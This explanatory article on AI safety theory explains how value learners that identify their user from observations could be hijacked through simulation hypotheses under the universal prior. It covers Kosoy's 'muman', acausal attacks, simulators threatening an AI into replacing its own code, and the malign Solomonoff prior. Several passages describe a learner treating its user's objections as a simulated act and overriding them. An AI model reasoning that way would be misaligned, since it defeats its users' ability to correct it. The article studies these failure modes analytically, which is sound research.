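# How observation-based value learners can be hijacked by fabricated users

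## What is a value learner, and how does it know who its user is?

A value learner is a proposed kind of artificial agent that has no fixed goal. It starts out uncertain about which goals to pursue, gathers evidence about a person, called its user, and acts on its best estimate of what that person values. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) formalized the idea, which has since become one of the standard proposals in AI safety for getting a very capable machine to do what people want.

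A value learner observes its user only through its sensors, as camera pixels, sound or typed text. In principle it could come to believe that this input comes from a computer run by agents in another universe, who reproduce the user's outward behaviour but attach different values to it. The learner would then serve the values those agents chose while believing that it was serving its user. Theorists disagree about whether this could happen and which designs would be vulnerable. They have debated it in forum posts, comment threads, an interview and theoretical papers, but no experiment has tested it.

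### Why leave the goal open?

The alternative to learning values is to write the goal down, which people do badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose slightly different from the one their makers had in mind. It also gives the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares) considers a superintelligent machine tasked with finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. The machine will act as programmed, but the program may poorly reflect the intentions behind it, because people who want a cure also want many other things that they did not think to mention.

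A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need a written goal. It receives a numerical reward from an evaluator and learns to act so that the reward is high. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this breaks down for a sufficiently intelligent agent. Their example is a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win. A more intelligent one notices that it could alter its own sensors to always report 1, whatever the result of the game. This is usually called wireheading.

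An agent can escape that temptation if its goal concerns the state of the board rather than the signal. Its designers then have to specify a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is. This is easy for chess but not for "make humans happy". The function must also work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which the designers may be unable to read.

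Value learning tries to combine the strengths of each approach. The agent cares about outcomes, as the utility-maximising chess player does, but it learns from experience which outcomes are good. Dewey claims that value learners can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, so long as their designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter make the same point in a table comparing agent designs, where the designer of a value learner must specify the probability of each utility function given an observation. So the designer no longer specifies the goal but must still specify how to infer it from evidence, which is where the problem of counterfeit users begins.

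### The formal picture

The agent acts and observes in turn. At time $t$ it has an interaction history

$$h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t,$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ an observation. The sequence of observations alone is the observation stream. For an agent with a camera and a text channel, each $o$ might be one frame of pixels plus whatever characters arrived since the last frame.

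The agent also holds a set of hypotheses about what produces its observations. Each hypothesis $q$ gets a prior probability $P(q)$, the agent's degree of belief before any evidence has come in. Bayes' rule then revises these beliefs: the new probability of $q$ is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that $q$ gave to the observations that actually arrived,

$$P(q \mid h) \propto P(q)\,P(h \mid q).$$

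The result is the posterior, which shifts weight from hypotheses that confidently predicted something else to those that predicted the data well. Two hypotheses that predicted exactly the same data keep their original ratio of weights, however much data arrives.

The same rule applies to beliefs about values. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, uses the example of a drone that can deliver someone's sandwich to their workplace or their home. Suppose the drone begins with equal belief in two utility functions, one that rewards delivery at work and another that rewards delivery at home. It then receives the text message "back at my desk". If the person would send this with probability 0.9 when they want the sandwich at work, and 0.1 when they want it at home (where they might also have a desk), the posterior for "work" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

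Dewey's rule for acting on such beliefs is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidate utility functions, with each weighted by its probability given the interaction history:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h')\,u(h').$$

Here $h'$ runs over the complete histories that could follow if the agent takes action $a$ now. The outer sum weights each history by its probability. The inner sum adds up the utility that each candidate function $u$ assigns to that history, weighted by how credible $u$ would be if that history happened. If the drone learns nothing more on the way, flying to the office has expected utility 0.9 and flying to the house 0.1, so it flies to the office.

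The weights in the inner sum are those the agent would hold after the future history $h'$, not those it holds now. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what goes wrong when an agent uses its present weights. His agent is evenly split between two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which utility function is right. With its present 50–50 weights, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Without asking, the agent would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it does not ask. With the weights it would hold after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Dewey's rule gets this case right because the answer is part of $h'$.

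Armstrong's own version of the rule differs from Dewey's in one respect. The credibility of a utility function depends there on which world the agent is in, not on what the agent has seen. In a footnote he faults Dewey's paper for failing to distinguish between worlds when the agent cannot observe the difference. For a sandwich drone this hardly matters. It matters a good deal if two worlds could look identical from the inside and yet contain different people. Dewey's weight $P(u \mid h')$ can in fact be unpacked into the agent's beliefs about worlds, by the ordinary rules of probability:

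$$P(u \mid h) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid h)\,P(u \mid q, h).$$

A value learner estimates what the user would want under each hypothesis about the world, then averages those estimates, weighting each by how likely the hypothesis is. Its estimate of the user's values therefore depends on the probability it assigns to each possible world and on who counts as the user in that world.

### Reading values off behaviour

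Inverse reinforcement learning is the most developed way to fill in the evidence term. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find good behaviour for a given reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's definition of the inverse problem, which is to work out the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. For example, somebody who walks to the kitchen every morning and operates the coffee machine probably values coffee.

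The learner needs an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. The simplest is that the person acts optimally, but this usually leaves many reward functions that fit the data equally well, and it makes a single clumsy move hard to explain. A softer assumption treats the person as a noisy expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one action is worth 2 units more to the person than another, they choose it about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often. This gives the learner a likelihood to put into Bayes' rule, so observed behaviour shifts weight among reward functions, as the text message did for the drone.

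Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the learner should not simply adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that learns that a person wants coffee should help that person get it, not want coffee itself. They also argue that passive observation is a poor way to learn, because a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible does not teach the task very well. They therefore define a cooperative game, now generally called an assistance game, in which the human knows the reward function, the robot does not, and both receive the human's reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled this format from around ten possible reward parameters to roughly 10<sup>400</sup>, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also starts with a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not.

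### The universal prior

An agent that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule needs a prior to start from. A popular choice in theoretical work is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. Each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs an observation stream, and a program that is $n$ bits long gets weight $2^{-n}$, the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a fair coin $n$ times. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines the prior probability of a particular stream as the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with that stream.

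If two programs, one 200 bits long and one 203, have both reproduced everything the agent has seen, the shorter gets a weight of $2^{-200}$ and the longer $2^{-203}$, so the shorter has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the agent would believe the shorter with probability 8/9. More data will not change this as long as both keep predicting correctly. If the shorter program then gets the next frame wrong, its weight falls to zero and the agent believes the longer one instead. If the lengths had differed by 10 bits, the shorter program would have had 1,024 times the weight.

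This prior is appealing because it puts a number on Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations, and rules out no computable hypothesis in advance. But nobody can compute it exactly, because there is no general way to find out which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for prediction in the long run but could easily reverse a gap of three bits.

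An agent that plans with this prior is called AIXI. Marcus Hutter defined it as an idealised standard for general intelligence, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that it is not computable either. Much of the theory about value learners borrows AIXI's framework.

### Cartesian agents and bridge rules

Each hypothesis in AIXI's prior is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's observations. A fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment, and nothing in the environment can overwrite how the agent chooses actions. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but never supposes that the game is computing the player.

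Real machines are made of the same stuff as everything around them, and someone can unplug or modify them. The assumption that an agent is separate from its environment is nonetheless very common. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls such agents "dualistic", finds it throughout the best current theories of rational agency, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation of the two as typical of single-agent reinforcement learning.

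A Cartesian agent cannot use a physical theory by itself as a hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, explained why to Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A physical theory describes fields and particles, but the agent's hypotheses have to predict what the agent will observe. The equations of quantum field theory don't specify what a camera will show when it turns two degrees to the right. A usable hypothesis also needs a translation from the physical description to the agent's observations, which is called the bridge rule.

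A program that correctly simulates the whole physical world, down to the last particle, still needs more instructions to output what an agent's camera records. It has to find the camera in the simulated universe, work out how much light falls on each point of the sensor at each moment, turn those amounts into numbers the way this model of camera does, and output the numbers in the order the agent receives them. These instructions take up bits, and under the universal prior they count towards the length of the hypothesis just as the laws of physics do.

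Different combinations of physical laws and bridge can explain the same observations. If one corner of every picture is dark, the room may be dark there, or the lens may be dirty. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* constructs two such hypotheses for a toy world of coloured tiles. One has complicated laws and a simple link between world and perception, while the other has simple laws and a complicated link. Both account for everything seen so far, but they differ on what the tiles are doing.

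Kosoy uses a towel to illustrate how odd Cartesian reasoning can get. Someone throws the towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent might then consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds except while all the pixels are black, when some constant of nature takes a different value. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because a law of nature that singled out one covered camera would be absurdly contrived. But a Cartesian agent judges a hypothesis by how simple it is to express in terms of the agent's own input stream. "All pixels are black" is among the simplest things one can say about that input, so the exception adds very few bits to the hypothesis.

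### Two ways to pick out a user

An assistance game has, by definition, a human as one of its two players, and the robot sees the human's actions labelled as the human's. Inverse reinforcement learning likewise begins with "an actor" whose behaviour somebody has already measured. A real machine receives unlabelled pixels and characters, so its design must connect some of this input to the person it is meant to serve.

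The easy way to identify the user is from the agent's observations. The designer stipulates that the user is whoever types at this keyboard, or whoever shows this face to the camera. The designer doesn't need to write this out as a definition, because connecting the text channel to the learning algorithm's input for "human's actions" is enough. This is observation-based identification, which defines the user as whatever produces a certain pattern in the agent's observation stream.

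For a Cartesian agent, the keyboard is a channel on which characters arrive, and "this face" is an arrangement of pixels. "Whoever types at this keyboard" sounds to a human reader like a description of someone at a desk because we think of the keyboard as an object in a room. But an observation-based description refers only to the agent's input stream. It specifies what the user's effects on the input look like, but not what kind of thing causes them. Adding detail (a voice, a password, a habit of misspelling "necessary") makes the pattern harder for a human impostor to copy, but each detail is another pattern in the same stream.

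The other way is to identify the user by their place in the physical world, for instance as the person typing on the keyboard attached to the agent's machine. To do this, the agent needs hypotheses that describe the world from outside, and a way to find itself in them. Kosoy proposes that the agent, which knows its own program, search each hypothetical universe for the place where that program is running. Once the agent has located itself, it still needs a further step to identify the user.

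The physical and observation-based descriptions usually refer to the same user, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. They disagree if, after the user has gone home, a technician disconnects the keyboard and plays a log of the user's old messages into the text channel. Under the physical description, the user is still the person who went home, so an agent that carries on as before is mistaken about the world and could in principle discover this. Under the observation-based description, the agent is not mistaken, because the playback produces the pattern and is therefore the user.

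Formal work on value learning mostly rules out such cases by assumption. Everitt and Hutter, for example, distinguish the reward that a human principal gives from the reward that the agent observes, but they assume that the two differ only if the agent deliberately tampers with its sensors. They then remove its incentive to do so. This assumption is sensible for a laboratory robot, but it does not cover an agent that leaves its sensors alone and is unsure what is producing the signals they receive.

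For that agent, which identifies its user by observation, the term $P(u \mid q, h)$ in the earlier average over hypotheses, $\sum_q P(q \mid h)\,P(u \mid q, h)$, describes the values of whatever $q$ says produces the pattern. Every hypothesis that reproduces the stream contains something that fits the description of the user, but that thing can differ between hypotheses and need not be a person.

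## What is a fabricated user, and how does it change what the AI pursues?

Kosoy described a case of this kind in a forum comment on an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" because some programs in it contain whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who could shape the programs' output to influence anyone who relies on the prior.

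Kosoy replied that the problem was worse than Christiano seemed to think, because it would affect most realistic AI designs and not only exotic ones built on the universal prior. She imagined an alien superintelligence, Mu, with strong incentives to simulate a particular AI. If that AI has good reason to believe Mu exists, it should think it is probably inside Mu's simulation. If it also uses inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, Kosoy wrote, Mu will "convince" it that what looks like a human is actually a "muman", whose true values are Mu's and which pretends to be human only to take over the learning process.

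A muman is a fabricated user that exists inside one of the learner's hypotheses. It produces the same pattern of observations as the real user but has different values. A simulation hypothesis is one in which agents, called simulators, compute the learner's observations. The ordinary hypothesis is that the learner is in the physical world we believe we live in, with a real user.

The learner considers what could be producing its observations and concludes, by itself, that Mu is a likely explanation. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, every character that reaches the learner comes from the real user, rather than from an impostor who stole the user's password. Mu doesn't send the learner a message either. Alignment researchers call this an acausal attack, because the simulators influence the learner only through its beliefs about them, with no physical contact.

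The learner will take Mu seriously only if its prior gives simulation hypotheses enough weight, which might happen if a simulation is a shorter explanation of its input than a physical world plus a bridge rule. If the learner does take Mu seriously, the rules it already uses determine how its goals change.

### From a belief about the world to a goal

Kosoy's comment contains no derivation, but one can be built from Bayes' rule and Dewey's rule for choosing actions. Suppose a learner runs a factory for a user who wants antibiotics and has been typing requests for them all year. The ordinary hypothesis, $O$, is that a human typed those requests and meant them. The simulation hypothesis, $S$, is that a muman typed them but really wants steel cubes. Both hypotheses predicted every keystroke equally well.

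The odds between $S$ and $O$ therefore stay the same as in the prior. If $S$ is three bits shorter than $O$, those odds are 8 to 1 in favor of $S$, and after a year of requests for antibiotics the learner still believes with probability 8/9 that it is in a simulation.

Suppose also that the learner is certain what the typist wants under each hypothesis. This is a strong assumption, and much depends on it. The probability that the user wants cubes is then

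$$P(\text{cubes} \mid h) = \tfrac{8}{9} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0 = \tfrac{8}{9}.$$

Suppose each utility function assigns 1 to a factory that makes its favoured product and 0 to a factory that makes the other. Making antibiotics then has an expected utility of 1/9 and making cubes has 8/9, so the learner makes cubes. It has applied its rules correctly and is still trying to serve its user.

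Armstrong's cake-baking agent had a good reason to ask which utility function was right, because the answer would change what it did. The factory's learner gains nothing by asking the typist what to make, because the answer cannot change its choice. $O$ predicts the answer "antibiotics" because the human wants them, and $S$ predicts it because the muman is keeping up its pretence, so the odds remain 8 to 1 after the answer arrives.

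The user could not solve the problem by noticing the cubes and objecting. $S$ predicts the same alarmed message that a real human would send, and the learner interprets it as part of the muman's act. To make such predictions, the simulators must compute how the user responds to the learner, how the learner responds to that, and so on. If the simulated user failed to react when the learner changed its behaviour, the learner could reject $S$ at once.

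The learner's choice depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If antibiotics were worth ten times as much on the human's utility function as cubes are on the muman's, making antibiotics would have an expected utility of 10/9, against 8/9 for cubes. The learner would then make antibiotics, even though it believed it was probably in a simulation. At odds of 8 to 1, this happens whenever the human's stakes are more than eight times the muman's. Comparing the stakes requires a common scale for the two utility functions, which Dewey's rule assumes. Kosoy accepts that an agent that already knew its utility function could use such a difference in stakes to act as if it were outside the simulation, but a value learner must first discover its utility function, and Mu attacks that process.

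### Why the real factory makes cubes

Mu can interfere only with the learners that it simulates. A participant in the same discussion asked why this would trouble a learner outside the simulation, which should recover its user's values safely. The real learner doesn't know that it is outside, and a simulated learner with the same program and history would do exactly the same thing. Neither can adopt one plan for the simulation and another for the physical world without knowing which it is in. So the learner chooses cubes for the muman's sake, and if $O$ is true, that command goes to a real factory.

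Mu has no use for steel cubes inside its own simulation, where they are only numbers in a computer. To gain anything, it must make sure the action that looks best inside the simulation is also the action it wants someone to perform in our universe. This is easy with cubes, because the same command produces them in both places. It would be harder if Mu wanted something that depended on details of our world that it could not work out.

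Mu doesn't have to exist for this to happen. The calculation uses only the learner's degrees of belief, so the factory would make the same cubes even if nobody had ever run such a simulation.

### When the simulators change what the user will do

The muman never does anything that the human wouldn't do. Simulators could instead change the user's behaviour at a point the learner has not yet observed. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a forum post about making predictors safe, describes the effect on inverse reinforcement learning. The learner infers a utility function by observing a "teacher", so anyone who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort the utility function.

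In the post's example, people build a program that predicts the next bits in a sequence, and they use it to find out what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thinking, without waiting the year. A similar forecast about its user might be useful to a value learner, since people probably know better what they want after a year of thought. Suppose the factory's learner tries to predict what its user would request after that year. $O$ predicts antibiotics and $S$ predicts cubes. Their predictions have been identical until now, so the odds still favor $S$ by 8 to 1, and the learner assigns probability 8/9 to its user asking for cubes.

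A learner that infers values from behaviour alone can include this predicted behaviour in its inference. If $b$ is what the user will do later, then under any hypothesis $q$

$$P(u \mid q, h) = \sum_b P(b \mid q, h)\,P(u \mid h, b).$$

The second term inside the sum is the learner's interpretation of the user's complete behaviour, past and future, and it's the same in every world. The simulators change only the first term, which is the forecast. Suppose the learner assigns 0.95 probability to the user wanting whatever they ask for after the year of thought. Its probability that the user wants cubes is then 8/9 × 0.95 + 1/9 × 0.05, or 0.85, even though the user has never asked for a cube.

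Under Dewey's rule, the learner considers possible future histories, including messages the user has not yet sent, so this can happen without a special forecasting step. A learner that wrongly expects a request for cubes is therefore already planning for a user who wants them.

If the learner waits, it can discover its mistake. Suppose the year passes and the person asks for antibiotics, which $O$ had predicted with probability 0.99 and $S$ with 0.01. The odds for the simulation fall from 8:1 to about 0.08:1, or a probability of about 7 per cent. The learner then goes back to making antibiotics.

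The simulators therefore have to choose carefully when the two hypotheses diverge, because each failed prediction about the user would reduce the weight of $S$. The commenter expects them to delay the divergence long enough that the designers can't protect the learner just by having it watch the user for a long time before it acts. The false prediction only has to go unrefuted until the learner does something irreversible.

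Kosoy gave Filan an example in which something wonderful will happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a program with different source code, and something horrible will happen if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself. The wonderful thing never happens, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new program is in charge and does what the simulators want.

Some predictions are never tested. To decide whether to obey an order, the learner may need to predict what would happen if it refused. If it then obeys, it never finds out whether the prediction was right. Filan mentions constructions that take this further, in which simulators prescribe an exact policy and threaten terrible consequences for any departure from it. An AI that believes the threat never departs from the policy, so it never discovers that the threat was empty.

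The person in the altered prediction could be a real human. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers aliens who use some of their galaxies to build "zoos", physical planets similar to those where life evolves naturally. The aliens then use nanobots to influence what the person in the sealed room says. A learner that could recognise simulated people would correctly accept this person as real but still expect the wrong answer.

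False predictions can also mislead agents that don't learn values. A chess machine with a written goal might predict that it will lose every future game unless it hands its controls to a stranger. It would hand them over, but its goal would still be to win at chess. Kosoy thinks a machine built only to make forecasts would be at risk too, because the simulators could choose whichever forecast would have irreversible consequences in our universe.

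False predictions about the user can corrupt a value learner's goal, but the muman corrupts it without any false prediction. A learner that believes in the muman may correctly predict every message from its user and still pursue steel cubes, so its designers could check its predictions against events for years and find nothing wrong.

### Can an exact copy want something else?

That makes the muman very hard to detect, but it's less clear that it can change the learner's goal. The factory calculation assumed that the learner, if it believed $S$, would know that the typist wanted cubes. But inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and the muman behaves exactly like the human.

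Take a learner that starts with the same prior over reward functions in every world and assumes everywhere that people act as noisy experts. It gives cubes and antibiotics equal prior probability. It assumes that someone who wants antibiotics would send the observed request with probability 0.9, and that someone who wants cubes would send it with probability 0.1. Under $O$, it concludes with probability 0.9 that the typist wants antibiotics. Under $S$ it sees the same request, does the same sum and gets the same answer. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

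$$P(\text{antibiotics} \mid h) = \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.9 = 0.9.$$

The probability of the simulation no longer matters. The learner would still make antibiotics even if it were a million times more confident in Mu than in the physical world. The muman may secretly love cubes in Mu, but the learner doesn't use that fact when it infers the reward. This limitation, which Kosoy's comment doesn't discuss, follows from Bayes' rule whenever the prior over rewards and the model of behaviour are the same in every world.

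The muman can succeed only if the learner's beliefs about the world affect its beliefs about motives. This can happen through the prior over rewards. A learner that believes Mu built the typist may conclude that Mu probably made the typist want cubes. It can also happen through the model of how values lead to behaviour. The learner may expect a muman that wants cubes to ask for antibiotics anyway, as part of its disguise.

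The table shows what happens under $S$ with either change, both or neither. It assumes that the user sends five requests for antibiotics, each counted as separate evidence, and that someone who wants antibiotics sends each request with probability 0.9. The last column averages over $S$ and $O$ at odds of 8 to 1, where $O$ keeps the original prior and model of behaviour.

| Prior under $S$ that the typist wants cubes | Chance under $S$ that a typist who wants cubes asks for antibiotics | Belief in cubes under $S$ after one request | Belief in cubes under $S$ after five requests | Overall belief in cubes after five requests |
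|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 92% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 99% | 99% | 88% |

If the learner suspects that Mu shaped the typist's values but does not expect a disguise, it at first believes the typist wants cubes, then changes its mind as the requests accumulate. If it expects a disguise but has no particular view of what Mu would have built the typist to want, the requests are not evidence either way, and the probability it assigns to cubes under $S$ stays at one half. With equal stakes, it still makes antibiotics, because $O$ favors them. After five requests, only a learner that both suspects Mu's influence and expects a disguise chooses cubes. Kosoy's muman fits this last case, since it has Mu's values and pretends to be human.

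The simulators couldn't get this result by copying the user's brain exactly, because the copy would also have the user's motives. The muman has to be more like an actor, working out what the human would do and then doing it for its own reasons. The simulators can invent such differences wherever the learner hasn't observed the user, and a camera and a text channel reveal very little about what goes on inside someone's head.

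The simulators might not need an actor. Under observation-based identification, the user is whatever produces the keystrokes, and in a simulation this could be Mu's own software. A learner that inferred the purpose of the keystrokes would then learn Mu's purposes directly. Kosoy's comment does not raise this possibility, but it follows from defining the user by a pattern in the input.

### How much behaviour leaves open

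A muman is conceivable only because different values can lead to the same behaviour. This problem was already present in the first algorithms for inferring rewards. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. To choose among the rewards that fit, they added rules such as preferring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one.

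Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They split each explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For example, a woman who drinks tea every morning may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. Or she might hate tea and reliably choose the worst drink available, or have no preferences and drink tea by reflex.

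Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot rely on simplicity alone to select the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. They concluded that the learner also needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

A muman is another such combination, with a reward for steel cubes and a planner that imitates a human. The ambiguity makes the muman possible but gives the learner no reason to prefer it. The learner needs some assumption to conclude that the woman likes tea, and if it makes the same assumption in every world, it will conclude the same about an exact copy of her. The simulators gain only if the learner drops that assumption when it considers their world.

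Later work shows that stronger assumptions reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a noisy expert whose behaviour the learner knows perfectly. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a]$$

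leads to exactly the observed behaviour. Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\lambda$ measures how noisy the expert is, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the expert discounts rewards one step later. Since the learner can choose $v$ freely, it has infinitely many candidates. But Cao and colleagues proved that it can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if it observes the same expert in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors.

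Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because different reward functions can lead to the same actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which differences between reward functions various kinds of data leave unresolved, and when those differences affect what the learner does.

None of this research concerns simulators, and its results don't rule out a muman. Cao and colleagues assume that the expert acts on the reward the learner is trying to recover, whereas a muman acts to resemble somebody else. Observing a muman in ten environments would show what the human it imitates would do in them. If the learner treated the muman as a noisy expert, it would recover the human's reward, and the muman would have no effect.

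This suggests that designers could defend the learner by forbidding it to use its beliefs about the world when it infers motives from behaviour. That would block a muman that copies the user exactly, but not simulators who change the learner's forecast of what the user will do next year. It would also make the learner worse at understanding real people. For example, a hostage who reads out a statement at gunpoint may use the same words as someone who means them, and the restricted learner would take the statement as sincere even though it could see the gun.

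## Why would the learner believe in simulators at all?

A muman has no effect on a learner that gives Mu negligible probability, as most people would. A preference for simple explanations might favor Mu, though most people would expect it to rule out an alien superintelligence interested in someone's factory. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program that contains aliens could be shorter than one that doesn't.

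### What it costs to find one camera

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from the fact that modern physics gives no observer a privileged position. The laws hold everywhere and don't specify which part of the universe a learner occupies, so a Cartesian agent has to add a bridge rule that produces its observations and turns its commands into motor movements. Kosoy and Appel expect this rule to take more bits than the laws themselves.

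Many of the bits needed to specify a real camera go to its location. In a 2016 post, Christiano imagines people who build a camera for their AI, collect a sequence of bits from it and use the universal prior to predict what comes next. He argues that even a physically perfect sensor would be hard to pick out because the universe contains so many places. It takes a fair number of bits to single out Earth among the planets, and many more to single out one camera on Earth. If a universe had 2<sup>250</sup> places where a sensor could be, specifying one would take about 250 bits, unless the camera's position had a shorter description. Describing how the camera converts light into numbers takes additional bits.

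Simulating only a person's surroundings, rather than the whole universe, does little to shorten a program that predicts what they type. Mark Xu, who restated and extended Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists four such programs. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from the beginning of time. The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating a universe takes far more computation than simulating a room, but the universal prior counts only a program's length, not its running time. A program for the room would have to include a description of the room, including the contents of the typist's memory. A program for the universe can produce the room from the laws of physics and a simple starting state, but it also needs instructions for finding the typist, which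 Xu expects to be very complicated.

Nothing in the laws implies that observations usually come from eyes and cameras. Kosoy and Appel remark that such an agent would at first find it equally plausible that it was a robot or a random clump of dust in outer space, since the bridge rules for the two are about equally long.

### A shorter route through another universe

Xu uses a programming joke to explain why the shortest program in one language might run most of its code in another. He imagines a version of Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row. A long program written directly in this language would be ten times its normal length. But Python has a command, `exec`, that runs any text in quotation marks as an ordinary program, and the repetition rule doesn't apply inside quotation marks. So the shortest way to write almost anything is to write `exec` with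 every letter repeated, followed by the whole program in quotes. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, its shortest programs would run without them.

Christiano argues that a short program can specify a universe with simple laws and run it for an enormous length of time. Life may well develop from those laws and spread, without the program having to describe it. The inhabitants eventually discover that their physics is simple. They realise that short programs must therefore contain them, and that anyone who uses the universal prior will give those programs' output some weight. Some of them may want to influence other universes. They work out where in their own universe a short program would be most likely to read its output, and write there.

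In Kosoy's example, the simulators write the learner's observations into their equivalent of electron spins, which are easy to describe in terms of basic physics. Their bridge rule might then be "read the spin of this particle at these times". Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. A program might read one cell at regular intervals, and inhabitants who wanted to influence what it reads would look first at the cells that were on at the start, since these take fewer bits to specify.

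Xu also imagines a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control this program's output by moving iron, but the effort would be wasted because specifying the condition takes so many bits that the program has hardly any weight. The simulators would look for the places with the shortest descriptions, and they could write to many of them at once. Theorists dispute whether anyone inside a universe could tell which places a program reads.

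The simulators can control only what happens after they have evolved, so the program must begin reading very late. Specifying a late starting time need not make the program much longer, because some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, have short descriptions. A program that reads a camera on Earth also has to specify a starting time.

Xu tried to estimate how long a program for a universe with simulators would be. The shortest Game of Life program he cites takes six bytes, though a friend of his puts its information content closer to four. He allows eight bytes for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and two for the rule that reads the output. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest, because Xu supports it only with a ten-cell pattern that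 grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern, in a related game, that copies itself, and neither is anywhere near intelligent.

### Which input should the simulators imitate?

This program outputs whatever the simulators write. To predict one learner's camera, it must also specify that they write that camera's observation stream. If the chance that they would write it is 1 in $2^n$, this takes another $n$ bits. Christiano counts the bits for motives in the same way. If only one civilisation in a thousand would try to influence the universal prior, the hypothesis needs about ten bits to specify that this one does.

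The simulators have to choose our universe from all those they could simulate, and then choose a camera in it. They have an advantage in the second choice because they know what they want. The ordinary hypothesis specifies the camera by its physical position, as though every spot in the universe were equally likely to be the source of observations. Simulators would ignore places where no decisions are made, such as interstellar dust and the insides of stars, and concentrate on the inputs of machines that use something like the universal prior and whose decisions matter.

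*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that agents can take into account that someone is feeding a sequence into a predictor with a particular prior, which Solomonoff's method cannot do on its own. Theorists call this adjustment the anthropic update.

Xu roughly estimates the advantage. He guesses that one in a thousand decisions based on the prior is important, so simulators who ignore the others can give each important one a thousand times the attention, which saves about 10 bits. The program for the simulators' universe will also be short in some languages and long in others, so they can focus on learners whose prior measures length in a language where it is short. They lose little by ignoring the other learners, who would hardly believe in them anyway. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language,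 which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

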